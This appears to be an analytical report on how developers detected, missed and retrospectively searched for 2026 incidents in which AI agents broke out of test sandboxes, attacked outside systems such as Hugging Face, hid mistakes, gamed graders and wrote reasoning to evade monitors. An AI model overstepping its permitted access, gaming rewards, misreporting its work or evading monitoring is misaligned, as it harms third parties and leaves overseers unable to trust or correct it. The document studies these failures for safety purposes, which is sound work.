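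Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with the environments' owners to make its monitors more precise. Stricter criteria can slow review. In the earlier example, 120 flags arrive each week and reviewers can judge 100. If more careful checks cut their pace to 80, the queue would grow by 40 flags a week instead of 20. Having a second person re-examine a random sample of dismissals would take less reviewer time. If 5% of dismissals are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong dismissal, though the second reviewer would still have to recognise it.

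For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Previously, someone had to be persuaded that the activity should stop. The change should reduce the effect of fatigue, because responders are now expected to pause the activity when they are unsure.

Whether the rule would have stopped the evaluation on June 27 depends on what counts as a false positive. The alert was accurate, since agents were probing the network. But a responder could have called it false because no outsider was involved and hacking was the purpose of the test. The rule would work better if it required the responder to show that the model had stayed within its permitted limits, which nobody could have shown on June 27.

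### Obvious at the time, or only in hindsight

Mowshowitz argues that reasonable monitoring, including what OpenAI already used for its products, would have caught the agents. The evidence is fairly strong for the attack itself, since OpenAI found in preliminary tests that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack run it examined.

The server also held plenty of evidence. METR reports that the part of Artifactory containing July's main board held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on July 20. Around 1.2 million were pieces of the agents' messages and files. METR estimated from a random sample of the rest that over 90% also came from agents cheating on cyber tasks and under 5% looked like ordinary use. Anyone who opened a handful of entries by then would probably have seen that something was wrong, but the July figures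 don't show how visible the board was in May.

More monitoring would have helped less with the earlier warnings. Mowshowitz considers the staff's failure to pass on what they saw by far the worst of OpenAI's failures. In May and June, a better monitor might have sent more alerts to people who already knew about the board. Repeated alerts might eventually have changed their minds or made the board seem normal.

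Willison (2026), a software developer, was more forgiving. He wrote on August 8 that he could see how a company might miss a tiny subset of its training agents leaving messages in filenames on a package server. This is a reasonable comment on detection in May, but he made it 18 days before OpenAI disclosed that a team had seen the messages late that month, so it excuses only a failure to notice them.

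In hindsight, people can pick out the few signals that preceded a disaster and forget the many similar ones that led nowhere. OpenAI's research systems must have produced many odd events that spring, and the June 27 alert would have been one of them. The company has not published how many alerts its responders handled or how many involved agents acting outside their limits, so outsiders can't tell how much this one stood out.

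OpenAI wrote in its blog post that with hindsight some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". Mowshowitz took the difference seriously. It may be an accident of drafting, but "should" comes closer to admitting fault, and Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week.

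Judging each group by the rules and facts it had at the time helps limit hindsight. By that standard, the leaders who restarted the evaluations in July did best, because nobody had told them about the agents' message board, although they did know that agents had taken over a server. The case against the June 27 responders is stronger. They knew that agents meant to work alone were sharing the board and using it to move through the network, and they could have seen that this was outside the test without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. The May team is the hardest to judge. If it knew that the agents were not allowed online, it should have reported the broken rule, whatever happened later. If it did not know, the failure lay partly in a system that made permitted and forbidden internet access look the same.

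## Searching old logs for earlier misbehaviour

Developers usually still have the transcripts that people overlooked or dismissed, so they can go back and find what they missed. This is called a retrospective review. Anthropic discovered all four of its break-ins this way, and OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since the attack on Hugging Face.

Developers can search old logs only if they kept them, which is mainly a matter of policy because text takes up little space. At the 20,000 tokens per transcript assumed earlier, and about four bytes per token, 481 million transcripts would take up about 38 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Reviewers also need an index that lists every run with its model, task, network settings and transcript location. Without one, they can't tell whether a search that found nothing covered all the files.

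Developers searching old logs need a question that a program can apply to millions of transcripts. "Did the model misbehave?" requires too much judgement, but a simple text search can check whether a transcript from a supposedly offline exercise contains a public web address. Developers also need a reason to search, because few people look for escapes from a sandbox they believe is closed.

### Anthropic's searches

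OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic says it started its review on July 23, found transcripts in which Claude might have got online, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs.

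The company relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look and which terms to try. It chose this method because it had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly. Such a search can be very fast, but when the agent reports nothing from a folder, it may never have opened that folder. To check, someone has to compare the files the agent read with a full index.

Nobody seems to have made that comparison in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff came across another set in which models had internet access, which the first search had missed. They scanned it and found the January break-in. Assembling files for an outsider requires someone to establish which files exist, which a search may not. METR's involvement therefore led to a discovery before METR had published any findings.

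Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The first scan, for signs of internet access, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. About one in 1.3 million of the transcripts Claude reviewed belonged to a known incident. Anthropic doesn't say how many milder cases it found.

All four incidents began in hacking exercises built by Irregular. In the Claude Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its assigned target, then found a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories from the company's systems and deleted an account. It also found accounts there with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI,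 then used credentials leaked by a security firm's scanner to enter that firm's live database.

The research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It scanned roughly 9,000 other machines, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a configuration error stopped the command from working. It also broke into an outside party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. Anthropic's preliminary assessment is that this incident was no more severe than the other three.

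### How much of the delay came from volume

If Anthropic had run its one-day July search in May, it would probably have found the April break-ins then. It might also have closed the open connection in time to prevent the research model's break-in, since the date given in that model's reasoning is June 2026.

In the January case, Anthropic had no reason to search for internet access for about six months. After July 24 it had a reason and knew what to look for, but its search did not cover the right files, which delayed discovery by another one to five weeks. Reading logs did not account for most of the delay in either period.

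Anthropic says it had already found all four incidents before it scanned 481 million transcripts. The expense of that scan went into establishing that there were no more like them. A developer with far less money could have afforded the July search, at the roughly $11,000 estimated earlier. The Next Web drew the opposite lesson, reporting that finding the incidents had required the larger scan, which almost no other developer could carry out, and that "it still took until August to find a January incident".

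Log volume still had some influence. The July search was quick because it checked one kind of evaluation for one kind of sign. Searching every transcript for every conceivable fault would take far longer.

A developer that ran such checks routinely wouldn't have to read more transcripts than a developer that waited for a scandal. Each transcript needs reading only once, whether in the week it appears or seven months later, and a model can answer several questions about it in the same pass. Before July, Anthropic had no doubts about its partner's network. Its prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and the staff who wrote the prompts presumably believed it.

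OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search its old logs, even though the faults were different. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection that someone had left open. One company's incident can therefore give another a useful reason to search its logs, even when the cause doesn't apply there.

### Estimating what the searches missed

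Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. This is the capture–recapture method. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The method also works for faults that two searches find in the same records. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and the wide scan found four, including those three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, the same as the number already found, so on these figures no incidents remain undiscovered.

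With numbers this small, chance can have a large effect on the result. If there were eight incidents and the wide scan had found four of them at random, those four would include all three from July about 7% of the time. With nine incidents, the chance falls just below 5%. By the usual 5% threshold, the result is compatible with any total from four to eight.

A more serious problem is that the searches don't meet the formula's assumptions. The formula requires that either search could find any incident, and that one search is no more likely to find an incident because the other found it. The July search could not have found the January incident because it didn't cover the files containing it. Both searches also relied on signs of internet access, so an incident that was easy to find in one was easy to find in the other.

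Suppose, for example, that a developer's logs contain 20 break-ins, ten obvious and ten obscure, and that each of two searches finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each search finds ten on average, and about 8.2 appear in both. The formula gives a total of 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12, which is almost exactly how many the two searches found between them. The developer would conclude that it had found nearly all the break-ins, although about eight remained undetected.

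Anthropic's result gives no estimate of misbehaviour that leaves no trace of internet access. A model can delete a colleague's jobs on an internal cluster, or hide a mistake from its user, without contacting any public address. The first stage of the search would have discarded most such transcripts before Claude reviewed them.

A second search is more informative if it uses a different kind of evidence. A developer could compile one list of suspected break-ins from transcripts and another from network traffic records. If a model writes that everything is simulated, this may mislead whoever reads the transcript, but the traffic records will still show which machines exchanged data.

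Outside researchers have in effect run such a second search on OpenAI's agents, using traces the agents left on websites. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers found close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites in which agents coordinated to solve a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Vanderbilt University's public usage statistics showed that agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times.

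If OpenAI listed 100 affected organisations, an outside list had 12, and six were on both, the capture–recapture method would give an estimate of about 200 affected organisations in total. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation with the real lists, because the company's published summaries don't name the organisations. An estimate from the real lists would probably still be too low, because outsiders mainly find what agents leave in public view.

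### Behaviour nobody was counting

Searching old logs for internet access won't reveal a fault that nobody has defined. After the break-ins, Anthropic gave the name "biased reasoning" to one such fault, in which the model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is already doing. The company had seen examples before. In a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical. But until the incident analysis, Anthropic had not tracked the behaviour closely or measured it across training runs.

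Defining the behaviour made it possible to count how often it occurred. A prompted model reviewed RL episodes and flagged those in which Claude recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. The table shows the share of episodes flagged at three stages of training.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
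| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

These were mild cases, and Anthropic advises caution about absolute rates from a single classifier. If the rates are roughly right, anyone who read 200 random episodes would have found between three and eight examples. Researchers could therefore have noticed this behaviour without reading hundreds of millions of transcripts, but they needed to recognise scattered odd episodes as the same behaviour and decide that it was worth measuring.

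The dangerous form, in which the model claimed that the situation wasn't real, was much rarer. The model used this excuse when it attacked PyPI. In Mythos 5's training, 42% of the flagged episodes involved the model reasoning that the tests wouldn't check for a violation, and 19% involved a made-up excuse for giving up. Only 0.5% involved the dangerous form, which is roughly one in every 6,000 to 12,000 of all episodes. Someone reading 200 episodes would almost certainly have missed it, though the more common forms might have prompted a search for it.

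Once a developer has defined a new kind of misbehaviour, it can test old models for it as well as search old transcripts. Anthropic built twelve simulated scenarios that tended to provoke biased reasoning, ran each five times on its production models back to the Claude 4 series, and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. The older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos 5 about 4, and the two newest under 2. Biased reasoning was therefore probably present, at least in simulations, well before the incident that drew attention to it. The scores don't measure how often it caused harm in those earlier models.

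### Reading without a fixed question

To find a fault before an incident reveals it, someone has to read transcripts without knowing what they contain. The UK AI Security Institute did this with 6,390 of its own transcripts, in which nine models attempted each of 71 hacking exercises ten times. It wanted to know how the models had behaved and whether technical faults had distorted their scores.

Staff first read a selection of failed attempts from ten exercises and noted anything unusual. They then examined basic features of all the transcripts, such as length, message types and tool use. Finally, they searched for the patterns that seemed important, using keywords and having another language model label individual messages.

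One model, which the Institute calls B4, stood out at each step. Reading the transcripts showed that it tended to refuse tasks, often by typing its refusal into the tool meant for submitting answers. A chart of transcript lengths showed that about 30% of its transcripts had around 800 messages. In those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of an apology and a refusal. Across all 710 attempts, it used the submission tool 60,000 times, or about 84 times per attempt.

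The Institute's scoring program had recorded all of this as failure to solve the exercise. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that B4 lacked the skill, when at least 30% of the time it hadn't tried. The refusals were so common that people could find them without expecting them, by reading for a few hours and counting messages. Someone who read ten random B4 transcripts would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the long refusals.

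The Institute acknowledges weaknesses in the study. The staff who read transcripts had no standard form for recording what they saw, and their sampling method doesn't put an upper limit on what they might have missed. The language-model scans covered only a subset of exercises and applied labels fixed in advance. They also processed each message separately, so they could easily have missed plans that unfold over many messages.

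Checks of this kind might still have caught Anthropic's incidents. In three of the four, the model had trouble reaching its target, and in January it also tried repeatedly to quit and could not. Such evaluation faults spoil the results whether or not the model does harm. A researcher who was only investigating failed runs would therefore have had good reason to open the January transcript, and would have found a break-in.

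*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more automated method that OpenAI has applied to ChatGPT conversations. Reasoning models acting as judges first look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then check whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change. If it did, they quote the evidence and describe the fault in their own words, without a list of faults to look for. Models then group similar descriptions to reveal patterns.

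In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver a result by a certain time. It could not do this, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro and received one that deleted whole rows of data. The second fault was hard to see in the code alone because it depended on what the user had meant, but the user's annoyed reply revealed it.

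OpenAI found that conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Searching logs for these conversations helps find violations, but it misses many. If the mood worsens in a tenth of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain violations, they make up only about 18% of conversations with violations. In the other 82%, users didn't mind the violation or didn't notice it.

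In OpenAI's test, the method rediscovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone. For instance, GPT-5's faults more often concerned a less colloquial tone. Newer judges also did better on a separate set of labelled examples, where GPT-5 beat o3 and o3 beat o1 on a score that combines precision and recall. However, a method that rediscovers known faults may still miss unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also included more bad behaviour in the test set than ordinary traffic contains, so precision is probably lower in real use.

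The bigger obstacle here is that training runs and evaluations have no user to become annoyed. Reactions from websites and test machines could serve instead. For example, PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and the company that Opus 4.7 attacked stopped responding. A judge could start from blocked accounts, sudden outages and deleted uploads, then work back to what the agent had done. It is unknown whether these signs would narrow the search more than a user's mood does.

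### OpenAI's review of past activity

OpenAI's retrospective review grew out of its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026), OpenAI had found by July 30 that exposed credentials had also given its agent access to four accounts on four other public services. The company said it had so far found nothing else as severe as the main breach. It still said this in early October, although by then it had found many less severe cases.

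On September 16 OpenAI published six incidents of misbehaviour in training and research. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user in October 2025 and January 2026. In another case, an unreleased model inserted directions to ignore developer messages into the summaries it wrote for its own later use. OpenAI identified 27 such summaries.

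According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered at least three of the incidents on May 25, 2026. They included one of the uploads, which had gone unrecognised for between nearly four and nearly eight months. The shared date suggests that staff found these cases together while going through old runs. Another 114 days passed before publication, perhaps partly because OpenAI used to collect several examples and publish them together, a practice it has now dropped.

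The wider review is moving backwards month by month from the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a summary of the company's statement as of September 25, adds that reviewers had found 53 instances in which agents posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI has worked with the hosts to remove most of the images.

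Starting with the most recent months makes sense because newer agents are more capable and the passwords they found are more likely to still work. But this further delays review of the oldest incidents, which have already gone unreviewed the longest. If each month of records took two weeks to review, reaching October 2025 would take about four months. By then, some of the affected websites may have deleted the server logs that could confirm what happened.

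The number of organisations OpenAI has contacted rose quickly, to over 100 by September 26, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Because the agents' acts took place months earlier, the rising total mainly shows how far the search has got and can't show whether OpenAI's agents are behaving better or worse now.

OpenAI has about 50 petabytes of data to search and expects the search to take months, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. That is about 1,300 times the estimated size of the transcripts in Anthropic's widest search. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day.

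Even that budget, about $60 million over four months, is too small to pay for a capable model to read everything. At the assumed $4 per million tokens, it would buy 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text, which is about 0.1% of the 50 petabytes. Much of the data may be images, program output or duplicates, and OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models. Even so, reviewers must be relying on cheap filters to discard nearly all of it, so what the company finds will depend largely on how good those filters are.

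Volume therefore explains more of the delay here than in Anthropic's July search. In Anthropic's exercises, any contact with the outside world was a sign of trouble. But some of OpenAI's research agents had permission to use the internet, and the company says they sometimes used it in unintended ways or without ideal restrictions. Reviewers have to decide whether each visit to a website was acceptable, which they can't do just by searching for web addresses.

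Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and a New South Wales government website in June. The company recognised the first intrusion on August 11, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, and the second seven weeks later, on September 29. The Guardian attributed the gap to the amount of data. Another possibility is that reviewers searched the June logs again with better filters and found what they had missed.

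New incidents also show reviewers what to look for in old logs. On September 20 an agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses. Mediafax reports that OpenAI then looked for the same method elsewhere and found other cases, some of which its monitors had already flagged but rated less severe than they should have. In some, the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, which led to the wrong conclusion that its attempt to get outside had failed.

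### When developers found out

The table gives the known dates for incidents at four developers. The delays look shorter for recent acts partly because acts that take a long time to discover haven't been discovered yet. An act from June 2026 that a developer had discovered by early October can have a delay of at most about four months, whereas one from January can have a delay of nine. Some of this summer's misbehaviour may not be discovered until 2027, which would lengthen the average delay.

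OpenAI has not said when it first knew about its agents' edits to DseWiki, the German programmers' site. Fortune reports that the site's moderators were already deleting the pages in June, and that an agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. People outside the company were therefore dealing with the effects about three months before the public learned the cause.

The empty Google row doesn't show that Google's logs are free of misbehaviour, because the row would also be empty if Google had never searched them. All dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

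| Developer and act | Act | Discovery by the developer | Disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model break into outside systems | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a UK AI Security Institute test | | | August 4 | Anthropic |
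| OpenAI: models upload files to public hosts | October 2025 and January | May 25 for at least one | September 16 | Fried and Sabin; Financial Express |
| OpenAI: model uses an exposed access key and invents figures | | May 25 | September 16 | Financial Express |
| OpenAI: models hide mistakes during GPT-5.6 training | | July 9 | September 16 | Financial Express |
| OpenAI: research model inserts instructions into its summaries | | August 9 | September 16 | Financial Express |
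| OpenAI: agents edit DseWiki | From May | | September, after outsiders found the edits | Fortune |
| OpenAI: agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August 11 | September 10, to the government | Mediafax |
| OpenAI: agents enter a New South Wales website | June | September 29 | October 2 | Bot Mutiny |
| OpenAI: agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | SiliconANGLE |
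| OpenAI: model exploits a real website in Irregular's test | | July 29 | | OpenAI |
| Google | | | | |
| Meta: model hacks a real company in a safety test | | | August | The Next Web |

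## What a fault does to training while it goes unnoticed

Training continually changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model that earns a high score by cheating becomes more likely to cheat again, and it keeps learning to cheat for as long as the developer overlooks the fault. An evaluation doesn't change the weights. If a model breaks into a company during a test in April and nobody notices until July, the company has a three-month-old intrusion to deal with, but the model is no worse than it was in April.

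### How rewarded cheating spreads

In the simplest mathematical picture of RL, training multiplies the odds of a rewarded behaviour by a constant factor each day. If the odds of cheating (cheating episodes divided by honest ones) start at o₀, then after *t* days they are

o(t) = o₀ · e^(kΔt)

Here Δ is the average score of cheating episodes minus the average score of honest ones, and *k* measures how strongly training responds to scores. Real training is less regular, because tasks vary and a habit learned on one carries over unevenly to others. The table assumes that cheating initially occurs in one episode in 1,000 and that the odds of cheating double every day.

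| Day | Episodes with cheating | Chance that 50 random transcripts include a case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 5 | 3% | 79% |
| 7 | 11% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 51% | Almost 100% |
| 14 | 94% | Almost 100% |

Rewarded cheating is therefore easier to find by sampling than a one-off break-in, because it becomes common. Someone who read 50 random transcripts a day from day 0 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one case by day 5, when 97% of episodes are still honest. Someone who first looked on day 14 would find it at once, but by then the model would be cheating in almost every episode.

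How fast cheating spreads depends largely on how well honest attempts score. Many RL methods compare a model's attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the average. If 64 attempts at an impossible task include one that cheats and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the cheating attempt beats the average by 0.98. If the task were solvable and 60 of the others succeeded honestly, it would beat the average by only 0.05. Broken tasks are especially harmful because only cheating is rewarded. Anthropic has found that environments open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

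Developers create impossible tasks by accident. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and set its "updated" time to a particular date and hour, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Another agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It exploited a flaw in the test set-up to copy the original into its submission, and was also rewarded.

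Later versions of the model inherit these lessons because each new stage of training starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that developers save regularly. A fault can also pass between models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. OpenAI now plans to run alignment evaluations on models that it uses only as teachers for distillation, and to filter model-written training data more strictly.

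### Early and late discoveries

Anthropic caught one such fault quickly. In February 2026, during the RL training of Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing these notes on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to game a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour, and changed the environments to keep the model from relearning it.

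A note to an imaginary reviewer does little damage, but it suggests that the model is trying to please its grader. OpenAI's alignment blog calls this reward-seeking, meaning that a model forms a representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Training checkpoints of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about their graders without special prompting. In Mythos Preview's case, the sign appeared in the replies, so staff could see it without searching the chain of thought.

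Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. It discovered the 2026 problem, notes to a non-existent reviewer, more quickly. That is some evidence that the monitoring tools it has built since Sonnet 3.7 helped, but this compares only two cases, and such notes may be easier to spot than reward hacking.

OpenAI recognised its fault later still. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face went through RL in May and June, but OpenAI worked out what that training had taught the model only after the attack. By then the loss was more than a few days' work, as OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and delayed its most advanced RL runs.

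Anthropic examined a problem with Mythos 5 before release but misjudged it. It trained two versions of the model. One included a few environments designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. The other left them out and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it. After the break-ins, Anthropic concluded that removing the environments had been a mistake and had probably made the model unusually misaligned. More monitoring of training episodes might not have helped, because the harm came partly from training that had been left out.

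### What a rollback discards

To roll back a training run, a developer returns to an earlier checkpoint. This discards everything the model has learned since then, including useful skills, and wastes the computing time that went into it. The developer then has to repair the environments and repeat that part of the training.

In a hypothetical 90-day run that costs $1 million a day, a faulty environment is added on day 40. A developer that notices on day 43 loses three days and $3 million. If it notices on day 70, it loses 30 days and $30 million, and if it notices only when the run ends, it loses 50 days and $50 million. The longer the fault goes unnoticed, the more likely it also is that colleagues have built on checkpoints saved after day 40 or used their output to train other models.

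A developer that discovers a fault late also has to work out when it began. With 30 daily checkpoints, it could test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the start, and repeat, which takes about five tests. This works only if every test is accurate. In the doubling example, the day 3 checkpoint cheats in 0.8% of episodes, so a test of 100 runs would miss the cheating 45% of the time. The developer might then restart from a checkpoint that already cheats. If it also hadn't fixed the environment, cheating would again reach half of all episodes within a week.

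The more work a rollback would undo, the more attractive it becomes to repair the model through further training. Some evidence suggests this can work. Partway through its RL training, Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 on Anthropic's simulated tests for biased reasoning, where lower scores are better. From that checkpoint, a version trained with more boundary-teaching environments reached about 2.8, while the released model reached 4.1. Further training therefore removed much of the problem, but not all of it, without restarting from the beginning. However, the tests covered only twelve scenarios.

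Repairing a model is riskier when the developer can't tell whether the misbehaviour has stopped or is just no longer visible. After three days, Anthropic could avoid that problem with little lost work by going back to a model that had not yet learned the behaviour.

### Training on the chain of thought

Before its April freeze, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on chains of thought. This training could make all later faults harder to find. In its August post, Anthropic says only that "a fraction of runs" was affected. Misconfigurations in its production environment software caused the error, and the company has since added technical measures to make a repeat less likely.

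Developers normally try to base rewards on a model's actions and answers, not on its reasoning, because a model whose reasoning affects its score can learn to write reasoning that scores well. Suppose honest attempts at a task score 0.4 on average, and undetected cheating scores 1. If a fault shows the grader the chain of thought, and the grader gives zero whenever the model has written about cheating, then cheating without mentioning it scores highest. Training therefore favours it over both honesty and open cheating.

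The grader can have this effect even if it isn't checking for misconduct. If it gives higher scores to tidy, confident reasoning, it will discourage the stray doubts and admissions that monitors rely on.

If a monitor flags 95% of cheating episodes in which the model reasons openly about cheating and 30% of the rest, it will flag 885 of 1,000 cheating episodes when the model reasons openly in 900 of them. If training on the chain of thought reduces that 900 to 400, the monitor will flag only 560. The model cheats as often as before, but anyone watching the number of flags would think that cheating had fallen by more than a third.

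A developer is more likely to find this fault by checking which text each grader receives than by reading transcripts, where the reasoning may simply look cleaner. How much the accident changed Anthropic's models depends on how many episodes it affected and what the graders rewarded in them.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much investigators can learn when a model doesn't try to hide its reasoning. OpenAI found that its models wrote very explicitly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive automatic graders. METR found that many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their commands but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, which a grader with the full transcript would have seen. METR suggests that the models may never have learned to guard against a grader reading their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. But it isn't sure, and the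 agents may instead have picked up the idea from the paper describing the evaluation.

### Training a model on 80 faulty environments

Anthropic suspected that flaws in its training environments had contributed to its models' break-ins. To test what such flaws could do, it trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own RL environments whose faults had arisen in ordinary development. For each environment, either monitoring had caught a model reward hacking during at least one real training run, or a quality review had found it hackable.

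Anthropic then tested the model in simulations based partly on its own UK AI Security Institute incident and on the Hugging Face attack. Another language model simulated the computer systems and made up the result of every tool call, so no real systems were at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to its developer and to outsiders. It would also tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, give advice on making biological weapons. In some tests it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat.

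For comparison, Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before the extra training and on several publicly available Claude models. None misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out long sequences of harmful actions to complete a task.

In September Anthropic reported running a simpler version of the Hugging Face test on a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 from the same line of research. The model received a hacking exercise that it could not complete honestly, and a warning that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. To reach the hidden text, it had to take over a simulated package server, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and use the access key this exposed to read private data. A message board held notes from other agents on how to do this. Anthropic made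 each step technically easy so that the test would measure the model's willingness rather than its skill.

The variant attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, and none of the eight production models ever did. The table compares the variant with four of the production models. It also shows those four models' results in two other simulations, which did not include the variant.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Tried to escape the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
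|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, trained to reward hack | – | – | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The uncertainty range for the 38% is roughly 26% to 52%, about what 50 runs would produce. If each production model also had about 50 runs, finding no attacks would rule out only rates above roughly 6%. The gap between the variant and ordinary Opus 4.8 is still far too large to be explained by chance. But the other columns show that production models readily did harm in different scenarios, even without this training.

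The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence of how often they do in practice. Anthropic concentrated 80 known faults in one model's training, whereas faults in a production run are mixed with sound tasks. Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production environments during the April freeze, but that figure doesn't show how many episodes the model spent exploiting them. To estimate the harm from a normal level of faults, a developer would need to train models with several proportions of flawed tasks and see where the dangerous behaviour begins.

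The test settings also limit what the results show. The situations were simulated, and Anthropic found that believing this seemed to make its models more willing to cause harm. In the hacking exercise, every production model that did something severely harmful had treated at least part of the situation as fake. An automated auditor was also trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

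Anthropic believes its investment in reducing reward hacking is a major reason its production models are less dangerous than the deliberately trained one. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the experiment gives it some support. It also fits Anthropic's less flattering suspicion that the faults it failed to remove may have contributed to the real break-ins.

### What OpenAI's agents learned from May to July

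On August 8, before OpenAI published its full account, Willison wrote that he increasingly suspected the key to the Hugging Face attack was that the trouble had begun while OpenAI was training a new model. OpenAI's later findings largely support this.

When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that agents had in rare cases learned to communicate through improvised channels, even when OpenAI had not enabled the official collaboration tool. These exchanges often began with a note that an agent had left for itself. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of its multi-agent training, which rewards cooperation. It says training then reinforced the behaviour, which probably made it more obvious to the agents that they could use the package server as a message board.

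In one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A developer that tracked only the total would have thought the problem was stable. Agents' attempts to probe the systems around them also became more common during training.

A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that rewards caused the rise, because a more skilful model may find more openings. The copied library and the altered timestamp are stronger evidence that rewards encouraged probing and cheating, since OpenAI could see that those acts earned rewards. OpenAI's technical report says that training reinforced both probing and unauthorised communication, but its blog post, published the same day, says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to what the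 model did in July.

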